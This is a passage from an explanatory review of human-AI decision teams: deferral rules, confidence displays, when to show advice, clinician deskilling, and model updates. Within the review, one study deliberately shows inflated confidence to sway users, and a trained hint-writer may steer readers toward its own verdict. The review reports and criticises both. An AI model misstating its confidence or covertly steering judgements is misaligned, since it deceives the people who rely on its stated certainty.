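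In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software problems and revised their estimates of success after each step. A model that detected partway through that it was failing could have handed the work to a person. But all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on problems they went on to solve. On problems they failed, the estimates rose more slowly but ended almost as high. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

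The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may predict their own success more accurately. But even a model that did this perfectly would also need an estimate of the person's chance of success to apply the deferral rule, and Barkan and colleagues did not ask the models for one.

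## Training an adviser for a person who keeps the decision

Many doctors, judges and loan officers have to make every decision themselves, so a model that learns to defer can't decide any cases for them. Designers can still adapt a model to these people by training it differently, adjusting the confidence it displays, or choosing when its advice appears. Each of these requires a theory of how people respond to advice.

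### When advice is worth accepting

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues use a simple theory of when a person should accept the model's answer instead of solving the case unaided. The model reports its confidence, c. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the case costs λ in time and effort, and the person gets it right with probability a. If c is the true probability that the model is right, the average payoffs are

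accept: c − (1 − c)·β = (1 + β)·c − β

solve: a − (1 − a)·β − λ = (1 + β)·a − β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when (1 + β)·c ≥ (1 + β)·a − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives

c ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose the person is always right, and the penalty is 0.5 for solving a case and 1 for a mistake. They should accept any answer with at least 75% confidence, because the effort they save makes up for the occasional error. If the penalty for a mistake is 5, the threshold rises to about 92%. This is the same kind of rule as Chow's for machines that can decline a case, but here the person applies it.

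### Giving up accuracy on cases the person will check

When the model's confidence is below the threshold, the person solves the case and the model's answer makes no difference. Ordinary training still penalises the model for errors on these cases. Bansal and colleagues instead train it to maximise the team's expected payoff, which for each case is

(1 + β)·p_y − β if the person accepts, and (1 + β)·a − β − λ if they solve it,

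where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The payoff for solving is a constant, so training gains nothing from making the model more accurate on cases that the person will solve anyway. As in learning to defer, a model with limited capacity can then concentrate on the others.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of cases, and the threshold for accepting an answer is 75%. If a model is 70% accurate on both groups and reports that confidence, its answers are never worth accepting, so the person solves every case for an average payoff of 0.5. Another model is 85% accurate on one group and 50% on the other. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 67.5%, but the person can accept its answers on the better group and solve the other group themselves. The accepted answers earn an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which raises the overall average payoff to 0.6.

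Bansal and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones. The table shows the results for linear models, with a person who is always right, β at 1 and λ at 0.5. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for team training. The expected payoff uses the model's own probabilities, while the actual payoff depends only on whether each final decision was right and who made it.

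| Dataset | Model accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (Fico) | 72.9%, then 48.2% | 0.487, then 0.500 | 0.575, then 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4%, then 73.9% | 0.529, then 0.529 | 0.594, then 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1%, then 87.7% | 0.694, then 0.760 | 0.800, then 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9%, then 49.9% | 0.485, then 0.500 | 0.520, then 0.500 |
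| Artificial, curved groups | 88.5%, then 86.5% | 0.687, then 0.766 | 0.790, then 0.784 |
| Artificial, built for the method | 85.8%, then 69.3% | 0.524, then 0.626 | 0.593, then 0.654 |

The expected payoff rose on five of the six datasets, but the actual payoff fell on five. On credit risk and reoffending, team training brought the payoff only to 0.5, which is what the person would earn without a model. The credit risk model learned to assign low confidence to every answer, so the person would never accept one. The ordinary models had been worth using on both tasks, judged by their actual payoffs. With neural networks, the actual payoff also fell on all four real datasets.

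Part of the problem may be that the expected payoff rewards a model for reporting high confidence. If a model is right on 80% of a group of cases that the person accepts, the person earns an average of 0.6 per case. The expected payoff is 0.36 if the model reports 80% confidence and 0.6 if it reports 100%. Bansal and colleagues describe this mismatch between expected and actual payoff as an example of a common difficulty in machine learning, that improving one measure doesn't always improve another. The mismatch persisted when they reduced the datasets to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model, so it wasn't just a failure of the training procedure. Searching directly for the highest actual payoff improved test results on the real datasets by at most 0.007.

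These experiments used only a simulated person, who took the model's confidence at face value, always chose the option with the higher payoff, and was equally accurate on every case. The last assumption leaves out differences like the one between day and night in the road example.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) makes the theory more realistic by estimating how likely a person is to accept advice on each case. Its algorithm, TeamRules, gives more weight in training to errors on cases where the person would probably follow the advice. It gives no advice if the estimated chance of acceptance is below 50%.

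### Changing the displayed confidence

People often respond to a confidence score differently from the rational person in this theory. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tried to correct for this by changing the score in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They first collected about 7,900 responses on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

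People changed their response only about half the time. On the paintings, they were right 64% of the time before the advice and 76% after it, although the advice itself was right about 90% of the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response, and another to predict by how much. They then used both to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. If the log-odds of c are log(c/(1 − c)), their adjustment is

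displayed log-odds = k·(log-odds of c) + b.

With k at 1 and b at 0, nothing changes. With k at 1 and b at 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and the lowest confidence that can appear is 73%. The recommended answer stays the same. The best adjustment had a large b, so even low-confidence advice appeared with fairly high confidence.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy improved more with the altered confidence on nearly all tasks. When they repeated two tasks with 100 people in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the altered confidence on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

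The advice was more accurate than the average person on every task, so almost anything that made people follow it more would probably have helped. The same adjustment could do harm on tasks where people are better than the model. The network trained on people's responses also predicted that people would be most likely to change their answers when the advice was confident and wrong.

### Does altered confidence mislead people?

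A display of 80% is false if the model has only a 60% chance of being right. The rational person with a threshold of 75% would accept the answer because of it, and would earn 0.2 on average instead of the 0.5 from solving the case themselves. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their system can mislead users, and say that the method isn't yet suitable for practical use.

The researchers suggest treating the change as a nudge. People have poor intuitions about probability, so someone who sees 70% may not react as strongly as they should, and a higher number may lead them to a better decision. But this works only for people who underreact, and the experiment used the same adjustment for everyone. The researchers say that a designer with a perfect model of one person could correct for that person's biases, though nobody has such a model. Even with one, a doctor might repeat the false number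 to a patient or write it in the notes, where other people would take it literally.

The benefit may also disappear once users notice that the scores are exaggerated. Participants answered only 32 questions and never found out whether the advice was right. Someone who used the system every day and learned the outcomes might realise that answers marked 80% were right only 60% of the time. They could then correct for the exaggeration, which would cancel the effect, or stop trusting the scores, which would be worse than having accurate scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same, and list adaptation as a question for future work.

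Another response to the objection is to leave the advice unchanged and control only when people see it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) use one model to make predictions and a separate policy to decide when to show them. The model is trained only for accuracy, so training doesn't reward it for distorting its estimates to influence the person.

### Learning when to show advice

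Noti and Chen had 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Each person judged 50 defendants, making their own estimate first. Their policy, which Noti and Chen had trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, then predicted whether the person's estimate or the algorithm's was closer to the truth. It showed the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted that one was closer, and the person could then revise their own.

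They compared the learned policy with four others, including a perfectly timed one that used the real outcomes. In the table, the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the error.

| When advice appeared | Policy chose correctly | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.770 | 0.578 | 30.5% |
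| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| Learned policy | 74.1% | 0.781 | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Perfectly timed | 100% | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72.3% |

People did better with the learned policy than when they always saw the advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic measure and 0.60 on the linear one, and the team beat it on only one of them. The quadratic measure is fairer because the linear one rewards extreme estimates, much as the expected payoff in team training rewards high confidence. With perfectly timed advice, people outperformed the algorithm on both measures, which suggests a better policy could achieve complementarity.

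Advice also seems to influence people more when it is rare. In the random condition, people who happened to see advice less often were more likely to follow it. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate them, and almost stopped giving estimates of 0%, which the algorithm never gave. People without advice chose 0% for about a tenth of the defendants and were more accurate than usual when they did, a strength that people kept under the learned policy.

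Selective advice has its own risks. The policy was wrong roughly a quarter of the time, and a person might take the absence of advice as a sign that their estimate was good. When estimates above 30% counted as high risk, the learned policy produced fewer false alarms than constant advice (23% compared with 38%), but people missed more of the defendants who went on to break their terms (51% compared with 42%).

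### Adapting the advice to each person

Noti and Chen's policy responds to a person's estimate but learns nothing about the person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, which is built to learn which form of help suits each user, starting with no information about them. For each new case, one version uses similar cases the user has already judged to estimate the user's error rate with each form of help. It usually offers the form with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries others to learn more. It needs the correct answer after each decision.

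Eighty people tested Modiste. On an image task, they could get no help, a model's prediction or the combined view of several annotators. The researchers had corrupted some kinds of image for the model and others for the annotators, so no single form of help was best for every image. This version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed policy. The comparison used the last 10 of 100 images, with only five people per policy.

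The second task used MMLU exam questions on four subjects, with an older language model to help. Modiste did no better than always showing the model's answer. Most people did better with the model, so there was little to personalise, though Modiste often learned to let people who were good at maths answer maths questions alone. Modiste can hide an answer altogether, whereas IntegrAI displays advice on when to ignore one.

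A system could adapt faster if it knew which trait to look for, such as a tendency to overrely on AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that this tendency was stable during a session but hard to predict from personality questionnaires. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, therefore tested for it directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice on easy questions. In a study of 147 people, two of these questions were enough to classify people as high or low overreliers with 92% accuracy.

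In a second study, 526 people worked under time pressure on logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. After two test questions, a policy designed for their type determined when some of them saw the AI's answer. Overreliers in this group saw it only when the AI was certain. The others nearly always saw it before giving their own answer, but on easy questions where the AI was certain, they had to answer first. The table shows people's accuracy in percentage points above or below the AI's, with half marks for acceptable but inferior treatments.

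| Policy | Everyone | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +4 | +3 | +5 |
| Designed for the other type | +3 | −3 | +8 |
| AI's answer always first | +4 | −3 | +9 |
| Random | 0 | −10 | +9 |

The matched policy significantly helped overreliers, but it made no significant difference for the others or for the whole group. The gain for overreliers also came from a very favourable setup. The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong, which is a much more reliable signal than a real model's confidence. The matched policy therefore hid every wrong answer from the people most likely to accept it.

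The matched policy also slowed the other group, who took 51 seconds per question, compared with 44 when the AI's answer always came first. A policy that fits people's present habits can also change those habits. Swaroop and colleagues found that the help this group saw early on affected how they used the AI later. In the second half of the study, they accepted wrong answers 41% of the time under the matched policy and 18% under the random one.

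More recent systems consider several traits at once. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes a system by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that accounts for a person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking, and the AI's confidence. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to choose between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. In experiments with 316 and 964 people prescribing exercise for fictional patients, policies trained for accuracy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In many cases, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The researchers also trained policies to help people learn, which may sometimes require withholding a correct answer.

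The timing of help can also depend on a person's current state. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) used skin sensors and mouse movements to detect when people were overloaded. Accuracy was 62% when help from a language model came at those moments, 55% when it came at random times, and 51% when it came at deliberately wrong times.

### Training language models to support people's judgement

A language model can adapt its wording as well as its timing. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) tested this with clinical questions from the US medical licensing exam and found that differences in models' language could affect people's decisions even when the models had the same information to present. Reporting accurate numbers doesn't prevent this influence, so designers have to decide what the wording should achieve.

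One option is to train a model to point out what an existing recommendation has missed. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, consider a doctor who has a vision model's prediction from an X-ray and a written radiology report. The language model reads both and picks out findings from the report that add to the prediction. Its reward is based on

(best possible payoff with the prediction and findings) − (best possible payoff with the prediction alone).

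A finding that the prediction already reflects earns nothing, even if it is medically important.

Guo and colleagues tested the approach with people on a different task, judging whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All 232 participants saw a recommendation based on one group of annotators. People who saw nothing else were right 49.8% of the time, and people who also saw the trained model's findings were right 60.9% of the time (95% interval 56.7 to 65.1). Another model's direct predictions contained more useful information in theory, but people who saw them were right 48.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may need to be able to interpret information before they can use it.

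Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on how people actually respond to its explanations. The task was to tell whether a Reddit post was written by a person or an AI. They collected 21,263 judgements from people who had read hints written by leading language models, such as a suggestion to look for informal wording. People were right just 51.3% of the time. The researchers used these judgements to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a post and a hint. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write new hints, with the reward

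1 + log(predicted chance that a person answers correctly),

which they stopped from falling below −5. The logarithm heavily penalises hints that would lead nearly everyone to the wrong answer.

In a randomised experiment with 693 people, the new hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. The best alternative, which used a language model's simulated judgements in place of people's, reached 55.1%. Hints trained to match an AI judge's preferences reached 51.0%, so hints that such a judge prefers may help readers little.

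The hints can imply a verdict without stating it. For the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too", a hint about neatly balanced contrasts suggests an AI, while one about informal emotion suggests a person. The trained model may therefore have learned to steer people towards its own answer instead of helping them judge the evidence. Testing people afterwards without hints would show whether they had learned anything. The experiment also had no group that simply saw the model's verdict. When Qwen 3.6 acted as a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the people with the best hints.

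Shu and colleagues trained their model on the responses of a whole population, so it gives everyone the same hints. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) adapted an assistant to each user's expertise by optimising its prompt rather than training the model. People used the assistant to answer certification exam questions under a time limit. The personalised version moderately improved their results and made the task feel less demanding. Non-experts preferred its detailed examples and explanations when they weren't under time pressure, but benefited less from them when time was short.

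## What happens when the person or the model changes

Learning to defer depends on people being as accurate on the cases a system sends them as their past decisions suggest, while onboarding depends on the model continuing to fail on the kinds of cases the lessons describe.

In the road example, the person answers the 400 night images and gets 85% of them right. If that falls to 75%, the team gets 570 + 300 = 870 images right, and its accuracy drops from 91% to 87%. The person should still answer the night images, because the model gets only 60% of them right. But if the person's accuracy fell to 55%, the model should answer them instead. Until someone noticed and changed the allocation rule, the team would score 79%, less than the model's 81% alone.

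### How the deferred cases affect the person

A deferral rule can change how accurate people are, because it decides which cases they see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined which cases three methods send to people: the 2023 loss from *Who Should Predict?*, a comparison of confidences, and a plain confidence threshold. All three deferred rare classes more often than common ones. In one set of chest X-rays, 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Systems set to defer about 10% of all images deferred between 38% and 48% of the images showing a collapsed lung. In another test, the researchers made one kind of galaxy rare in the training images. Its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and to 67% with the third.

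A model can reasonably defer kinds of cases that were rare in its training data, and this doesn't always produce a queue made up mostly of one class. If collapsed lungs were as rare among new X-rays as in training, they would make up 12% to 16% of the deferred ones, a more even mix than radiologists normally get. A queue that is 90% one class is more likely when that class is rare in training but common in use.

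To see how such a queue affects people, the researchers had 226 people recruited online sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. All the images were ones that a deferral system had passed to people. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Participants got no feedback on their answers during the task. The table shows how often they were right. The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.

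| Queue | Smooth galaxies | Non-smooth galaxies | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever kind of galaxy filled most of their queue. This interaction between the queue and the kind of galaxy was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the main effect of the queue was not, even though the last column shows that people scored about ten points lower with either lopsided queue. The likely reason is that the test gave the two kinds of galaxy equal weight. If you average the first two columns, the three groups score about 75%, 74% and 72%. But a team's accuracy depends on the cases it gets, and in the lopsided queues nine in ten of those were the kind that people had become worse at.

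Research on visual search would suggest the opposite, that people should have done worst on the rare kind, because airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss things that rarely appear. Pesenti and colleagues think that their participants instead expected a fairly even mix and changed some correct answers to get one, like students in a multiple-choice exam who start to doubt themselves when the answer is "A" several times in a row.

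The scores fit this explanation. In the queue with 90% smooth galaxies, people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. If they had judged each kind as accurately as the balanced group did, they would have answered "smooth" 67% of the time. Everyone had also seen six examples of each kind beforehand, which may have encouraged them to expect equal numbers.

The researchers looked for more direct evidence in the trials where people switched from their previous answer. In the lopsided queues, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers, but the balanced queue showed no such pattern. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and the evidence it provides is weaker than it looks.

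Suppose someone judges every image separately, with the balanced group's accuracy, but gets the queue with 90% smooth galaxies. Most of their long runs will be of "smooth" answers, so a switch after a long run will usually be to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong in that queue. Even with no expectations about the mix, this person would be right on about 73% of switches after a single answer and 31% after a run of five. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between images, which may have removed some of this effect. Telling some people the true mix and others nothing would be a better test. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling users that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they propose it as a remedy rather than a test.

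### Telling people that the model has deferred

People's accuracy on deferred cases also depends on what they are told about them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's best guess was right on exactly half. Twenty of the photographs came with no message, and the rest came with a note that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both.

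People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred, a significant difference. Seeing the model's guess lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Showing the guess without the deferral message lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs where the guess was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points where it was right. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct guess could improve their accuracy less.

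The researchers believe the note made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though they didn't measure how long people took. They also doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other tasks. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same test, the note helped both of them, but the other effects differed.

The study also illustrates that a person's average accuracy reveals little about their accuracy on the cases a system will defer. The researchers had estimated an individual volunteer's accuracy at 96% across all the photographs, but participants were right on only about 60% of the deferred ones, so a designer who had planned on 96% would have greatly overestimated their performance. This doesn't mean that deferral made anyone worse, because the participants were not those volunteers and the deferred photographs were hard.

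Deferral can be good for people too. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was delegating. Pesenti and colleagues add that the study compared delegated cases with randomly chosen ones, and that people given the delegated cases also felt more capable. A good rule should produce some of that improvement simply by picking cases that suit the person.

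### People who tire

People's accuracy also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. In one study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites that result as a reason to let the allocation rule change over time. Its ideal rule is the standard deferral rule, except that the person's chance of being right also depends on how far into the working session the case comes. The paper assumes that the task stays the same, so the model's chance of being right doesn't depend on when the case comes.

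The deferral rule has two versions. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for each step of the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also takes in whether the person's last known answer was right. That information is available only for deferred cases, so the network reuses the latest result until the next deferral.

The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts. Each expert's accuracy varied over 50 steps, following the record of a real annotator. The table gives the team's average accuracy in per cent.

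| Method | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deferral | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate output for each step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Both versions outperformed standard deferral by 1 to 3.5 points, mostly because they had learned in advance when each annotator usually got worse. The history of the person's answers contributed little. The recurrent network lost at most 0.4 points without it, and the version with separate outputs never used it. The history helped more when an expert departed from the usual pattern. It improved results by up to about 0.6 points when the researchers added a temporary drop of 15 percentage points.

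The systems also did better than standard deferral on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. For the X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of decline from a study of tired radiologists and exaggerated it to make differences between the methods show up. The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time, whereas real tiredness may reduce accuracy more on difficult cases.

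In a smaller test with real answers, Mou and colleagues replayed 200 answers from each of the three annotators in their original order. The recurrent network beat standard deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the first two gains were statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but the annotators were sorting tiny photographs of cats and lorries, so it is little evidence of how the network would perform over a radiologist's shift.

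The simulated experts also tired at the same rate however many cases they received. A real person may tire less with fewer cases, in which case each deferral would make their later answers slightly worse. Mou and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others (2026) that treats accuracy as a function of how much work the person has already done, and learns a deferral policy that accounts for this.

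A system that has nearly stopped deferring to a tired person also can't detect when they have recovered. The researchers suggest that it could defer a case now and then to check. They also warn that employers could use a running record of someone's mistakes to monitor them, and recommend using the record only for deferral decisions.

### New people and changing teams

A hospital may also replace the radiologist. A rule trained on one radiologist's decisions could then send the wrong cases to the new one. Tailor and colleagues (2024), whose method Mou's paper summarises, address this with meta-learning. They train the system across different experts so that it can adapt to a new one.

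*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that keeps learning while it is in use, as the available experts change. The system gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so if it defers to one doctor, it doesn't learn whether another would have done better. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but to learn about the others, it picks at random from the classes and the available experts with a small probability.

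They compare the system with the best single rule that someone could have chosen afterwards, knowing how every case turned out. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the system's expected extra loss compared with this rule grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of 2/3. At that rate, with 1,000 times as many cases, the extra loss would be about 100 times as large, so the extra loss per case would fall to about a tenth.

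The guarantee covers only linear rules. If people change a lot, even the best single rule may be a low standard, unless its inputs include something like the time of day. Choosing at random would also be hard to justify to a patient, because it means deliberately giving some cases to the person or model that the system rates as worse.

### Losing skills

Tiredness passes with rest, but people may also lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

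The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%.

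If the doctors had become worse at working without the AI, trials that compare examinations with and without it could exaggerate its benefit. In the second period, the AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the rate before anyone used it.

The study can't show that the AI caused the drop, because exposure to it wasn't randomised. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the result. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when a high rate was partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,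 found per examination hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

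| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish result.

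The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable help from the AI, since people who don't rely on a tool are less likely to lose the skill it replaces.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue in a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors may be reallocating their skills. When a tool reliably spots polyps, a doctor can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each one. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, the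 Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

The AI in these studies advised doctors who still examined every patient. Deferral goes further by removing whole groups of cases from the person's work. The driver in the road example would stop looking at day images. Losing skill on them would do no harm while the model handled them, but it would matter if the model broke down or a new version did worse on them.

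### When a better model makes the team worse

What people have learned about a model is most likely to become wrong when a new version replaces it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and starts to accept wrong answers.

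One experiment updated Marvin, the simulated AI in the assembly-line game, halfway through 150 rounds, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones, for example. These players earned more after the update. For others, Marvin also began to fail on objects it had previously got right. They did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new error boundary and lost money on each mistake while doing so.

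The same can happen with the road images. Suppose that a new detector gets 85% of day images right instead of 95%, and 90% of night images instead of 60%. Its overall accuracy rises from 81% to 87%. A person who still trusts it only by day now gets 510 + 340 = 850 images right, so the team falls from 91% to 85%. A new lesson would recover only two of those six points. The detector is now better than the person both by day and at night, so the best rule is to use it for everything, which scores 87%. The other four points are lost because the new detector and the person no longer have such different strengths.

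Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old model's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model gets right).

The score is 1 if the update adds no new errors, and 0 if the new model fails on everything the old one got right. For the road images, suppose the old detector got 240 night images and 570 day images right, and the new one gets all 240 of those night images right but only 510 of those day images. Then the score C is 750/810, or 0.93. The score is high even though all 60 new errors are on day images, where the person trusts the detector.

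The researchers therefore also define compatibility for a particular user. An update is locally compatible if it adds no errors on the cases where that user trusts the model. An update that made the detector worse only at night would be locally compatible for this person, even if its overall score were poor.

### Training an update to keep old strengths

Ordinary training takes no account of which cases the old model got right. To measure the effect, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a replacement on 5,000, for predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The replacements were better at all three tasks, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. (The lowest score, for deaths in hospital, is hard to interpret. If the old model had been right on 80% of all cases, a score of 0.40 would mean that the new one was right on at most 52%.)

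Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss. If L is the new model's ordinary loss on a case, the new loss is

L + λ·1(old model right)·L.

Cases that the old model got right therefore count 1 + λ times as much as the others, or double when λ is 1. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalising the new model for departing from the old one's probabilities, but that also rewards copying the old model's mistakes. A third version applies this penalty only where the old model was right.

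The penalty reduces accuracy. As the researchers raised λ for their linear models, compatibility initially improved with little loss of performance, but the loss became more noticeable beyond roughly the halfway point. A developer can therefore probably avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them means giving up part of the improvement the update was meant to bring.

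*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to ease this trade-off by fitting the update to an individual user, so the new model doesn't have to give up accuracy to protect cases that user never sees. This is feasible for a hospital with its own model, but less so for a company that serves one model to millions of people.

Even a perfectly compatible update can leave a lesson out of date. Suppose the detector stays at 95% by day and improves from 60% to 90% at night without making any new errors. If people still ignore it at night, the team stays at 91%. They could now score 93% by using it for every image, but they won't find that out if they never look at its answers at night.

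### How long a lesson lasts

Companies now release new versions of general-purpose models every few months, and sometimes sooner, so a lesson about one version may not be useful for long. If Marvin's error boundary changed every 75 rounds, and players took about 45 rounds to learn each new one, as they did for the first, they would spend 60% of their time relearning. Someone who uses a model a hundred times a day could learn a new version's errors quickly, but someone who uses it twice a week might not learn them before the next version is released.

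A new version's overall score doesn't show whether lessons about the old version still apply. Most warnings about GPT-3.5-turbo's school maths would be unnecessary for GPT-4o, which has fewer weak skills. But Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 with large numbers, even though their overall scores were almost equal. Anyone who had learned to trust GPT-5.2 with large numbers would have needed a warning as soon as they switched.

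Checking lessons at every release makes more sense than renewing them on a fixed schedule. Advice to ignore the detector at night is right as long as the detector's accuracy on night images stays below the person's 85%. To check this, a designer can run the new version on saved night images with known answers. With 100 images, the estimate would typically be off by 5 points or less, which is enough to tell 60% from 85%, but not 80% from 85%. The check takes none of the users' time, because their own error rates don't depend on the version. Designers can recompute a deferral rule from the same data.

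People need a new lesson only when the advice for some group of cases reverses. But saved cases from the old weak areas can't reveal new weak areas, so someone must also search for new ones with a method like IntegrAI and check that the descriptions are correct. At the current pace of model changes, that search may be needed several times a year for each model and task.

Some lessons should stay useful through many updates because they concern information the model doesn't receive. A doctor who has learned that the electronic record doesn't show when patients stop taking their tablets can use that knowledge with any version of the model that relies on the record.

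## Which approach suits which conditions, and how they combine

Onboarding requires people to remember where the model fails, while designers who use learning to defer need a record of where people fail. The table compares both with the third arrangement, in which designers train the model as an adviser.

| | Onboarding | Learning to defer | Training an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses between the answers | The person | The machine | The person |
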